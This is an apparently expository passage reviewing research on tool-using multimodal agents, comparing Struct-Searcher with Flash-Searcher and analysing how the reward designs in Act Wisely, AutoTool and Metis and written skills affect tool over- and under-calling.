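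Zhang and colleagues compared Struct-Searcher with Flash-Searcher, which also runs searches in parallel but doesn't keep a graph of rival hypotheses. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Underlying model | Benchmark | Flash-Searcher | Struct-Searcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | MM-BrowseComp | 28.8 | 32.7 |
| GPT-5 | HLE-VL | 15.2 | 17.3 |
| GPT-5 | BrowseComp-VL | 47.9 | 48.6 |
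| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MM-BrowseComp | 10.9 | 11.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | HLE-VL | 8.8 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | BrowseComp-VL | 35.1 | 38.3 |
| GPT-4o | MM-BrowseComp | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o | HLE-VL | 4.9 | 7.9 |
| GPT-4o | BrowseComp-VL | 28.1 | 31.3 |

Struct-Searcher scored higher in all nine comparisons, which is more convincing than any single difference, but the gains are small. With GPT-5, it gained 3.9 points on MM-BrowseComp, or about nine of 224 questions, and 0.7 points on BrowseComp-VL, or about three of 399. The paper also reports an average gain of 17.2 points on BrowseComp-VL across five models, but that gain appears to be relative to the same models answering directly, so it includes the benefit of having tools.

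The ablations vary the whole workflow or the underlying model. None removes only the rival hypotheses, so the improvement could come from the goal ordering, the regular summaries or the longer prompts. The researchers also didn't count wrong first guesses. The results fit the claim that keeping rival hypotheses open reduces drift, but they don't measure that effect.

### Does penalizing tool calls bring back under-calling?

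A model that has learned to use tools may start using them for everything. *Act Wisely* trains multimodal models to skip calls they don't need, as does AutoTool, the system described in *Are Tools Always Beneficial?* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The risk is that a model trained this way stops calling tools altogether, because that is the easiest way to avoid unnecessary calls.

The simplest reward combines a reward for a right answer with a bonus for making few tool calls. *Act Wisely* explains why this works badly. If the bonus is large, a wrong answer with few calls can earn about as much as a right answer with many, and the model stops making calls it needs. If the bonus is small, it has little effect because the differences in accuracy are much larger.

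The paper's alternative compares only right answers with each other. The model attempts each question 16 times, and an attempt with T tool calls earns the efficiency reward

r = 1 / (T + 1) if the answer is right, and r = 0 if it is wrong.

Training then favours right attempts whose r is above the average for right attempts only. Suppose three attempts are right, with zero, one and four calls. Their r values are 1, 0.5 and 0.2, which average 0.57, so training pushes the model towards the attempt with no calls and away from the other two. A second comparison covers all 16 attempts, including the 13 wrong ones, and uses only accuracy and formatting. It has a weight of 1, while the efficiency comparison has a weight of 0.15.

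The resulting model, Metis, used tools in as few as 2% of cases, compared with 98% for ordinary training on accuracy alone. It was also more accurate, scoring 91.1 on V* Bench, a test of fine visual detail, compared with 88.7 after the ordinary training. Raising the efficiency weight from 0.15 to 0.20 lowered accuracy on all five benchmarks in that comparison. On V* Bench it fell to 87.4, below the score with no efficiency term. The paper's explanation is that the model had begun to skip calls it needed. If so, raising a useful penalty only slightly can bring back under-calling.

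AutoTool makes the choice explicit. Before it reasons, the model writes a marker that switches its only tool, zooming into the image, on or off. Ma and colleagues add a tool reward to the rewards for accuracy and format:

- **Tool on, right answer:** +1
- **Tool on, wrong answer:** −0.5
- **Tool off, right answer:** +1
- **Tool off, wrong answer:** 0

They found that the model tended to favour leaving the tool off, because that mode earned rewards more easily. This supports the idea that under-calling can come from training in which direct answers pay well. To prevent it, they adjust the weight λ on the tool reward according to F, the share of attempts with the tool on:

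λ(on) = λ₀ + 0.5 − F and λ(off) = λ₀ − 0.5 + F

If the model turns the tool on in only 20% of attempts, AutoTool's training adds 0.3 to the reward for a right answer with the tool and subtracts 0.3 from the reward for a right answer without it. The last stage of training removes this adjustment and lets the model choose freely. AutoTool's accuracy on the V* benchmark was 21.8% higher than its base model's, and on POPE, another image benchmark, it was 44.9% more efficient than earlier tool-using models.

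The penalty of 0.5 could still discourage tool use on hard questions. Take λ = 1 and a reward of 1 for accuracy. If the model is right with probability p when it uses the tool and q when it doesn't, its expected rewards are 2.5p − 0.5 and 2q. Using the tool earns more only if p is greater than 0.8q + 0.2. If the model gets a question right 10% of the time from memory, a tool that raises this to 25% lowers the expected reward, although it more than doubles the chance of a right answer. This happens because a wrong answer is penalized only when the model has used the tool. The reward in *Act Wisely* avoids this problem because every wrong answer earns the same.

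A less obvious weakness of both rewards is that they count a call that tests a rival hypothesis as wasted whenever the first guess was right. In *Act Wisely*, an agent that names the right bridge and answers immediately gets a higher reward than one that first checks for other bridges nearby. Over many questions, this could teach a model to stop checking.

These papers don't show how serious the problem is for web search. AutoTool can only zoom. Metis can search, and 36% of its reinforcement learning questions were about searching, but the main benchmarks cover visual detail, documents and mathematics, where the supplied material often contains the answer. A better test would use questions that require a search, such as OmniGAIA's, and count how often the model makes no tool call.

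Chen and colleagues trained two open Qwen models on 6,035 example trajectories, then used reinforcement learning with a reward that penalizes skipping the supplied media, malformed tool calls and wrong answers. The larger model, with 27 billion parameters, scored 43.3 on OmniGAIA. That score reflects all of the training, so we can't tell from it how much the penalty for skipping media contributed.

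### Written procedures

A developer who can't retrain a model can give it written procedures, usually called skills, for particular kinds of task. A skill might require the agent to make a full transcript before answering a question about speech. Chen and colleagues listed common failures from 200 trajectories and used the list to guide three ways of producing skills. In one, people wrote down expert workflows. In another, the agent revised its own skills after learning only whether its answers were right or wrong. In the third, a separate agent extracted procedures from records of earlier runs.

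All three raised GPT-5.4's OmniGAIA score from 61.4 at high reasoning effort. The skills extracted from earlier runs worked best, raising it to 76.7, or about 55 more tasks. That is a large gain for a method that doesn't change the model, but GPT-5.4 reached 75.0 without added skills at extra high effort. So the skills may partly supply planning that the model can do on its own if it has enough time.

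Skills could reduce either failure, since a procedure can require a search or forbid the agent from including its own guess in the first query. The overall score doesn't show which failures became rarer. By that measure, records of what agents had done proved more useful than workflows that people wrote, so they may be a better place to look for good procedures.
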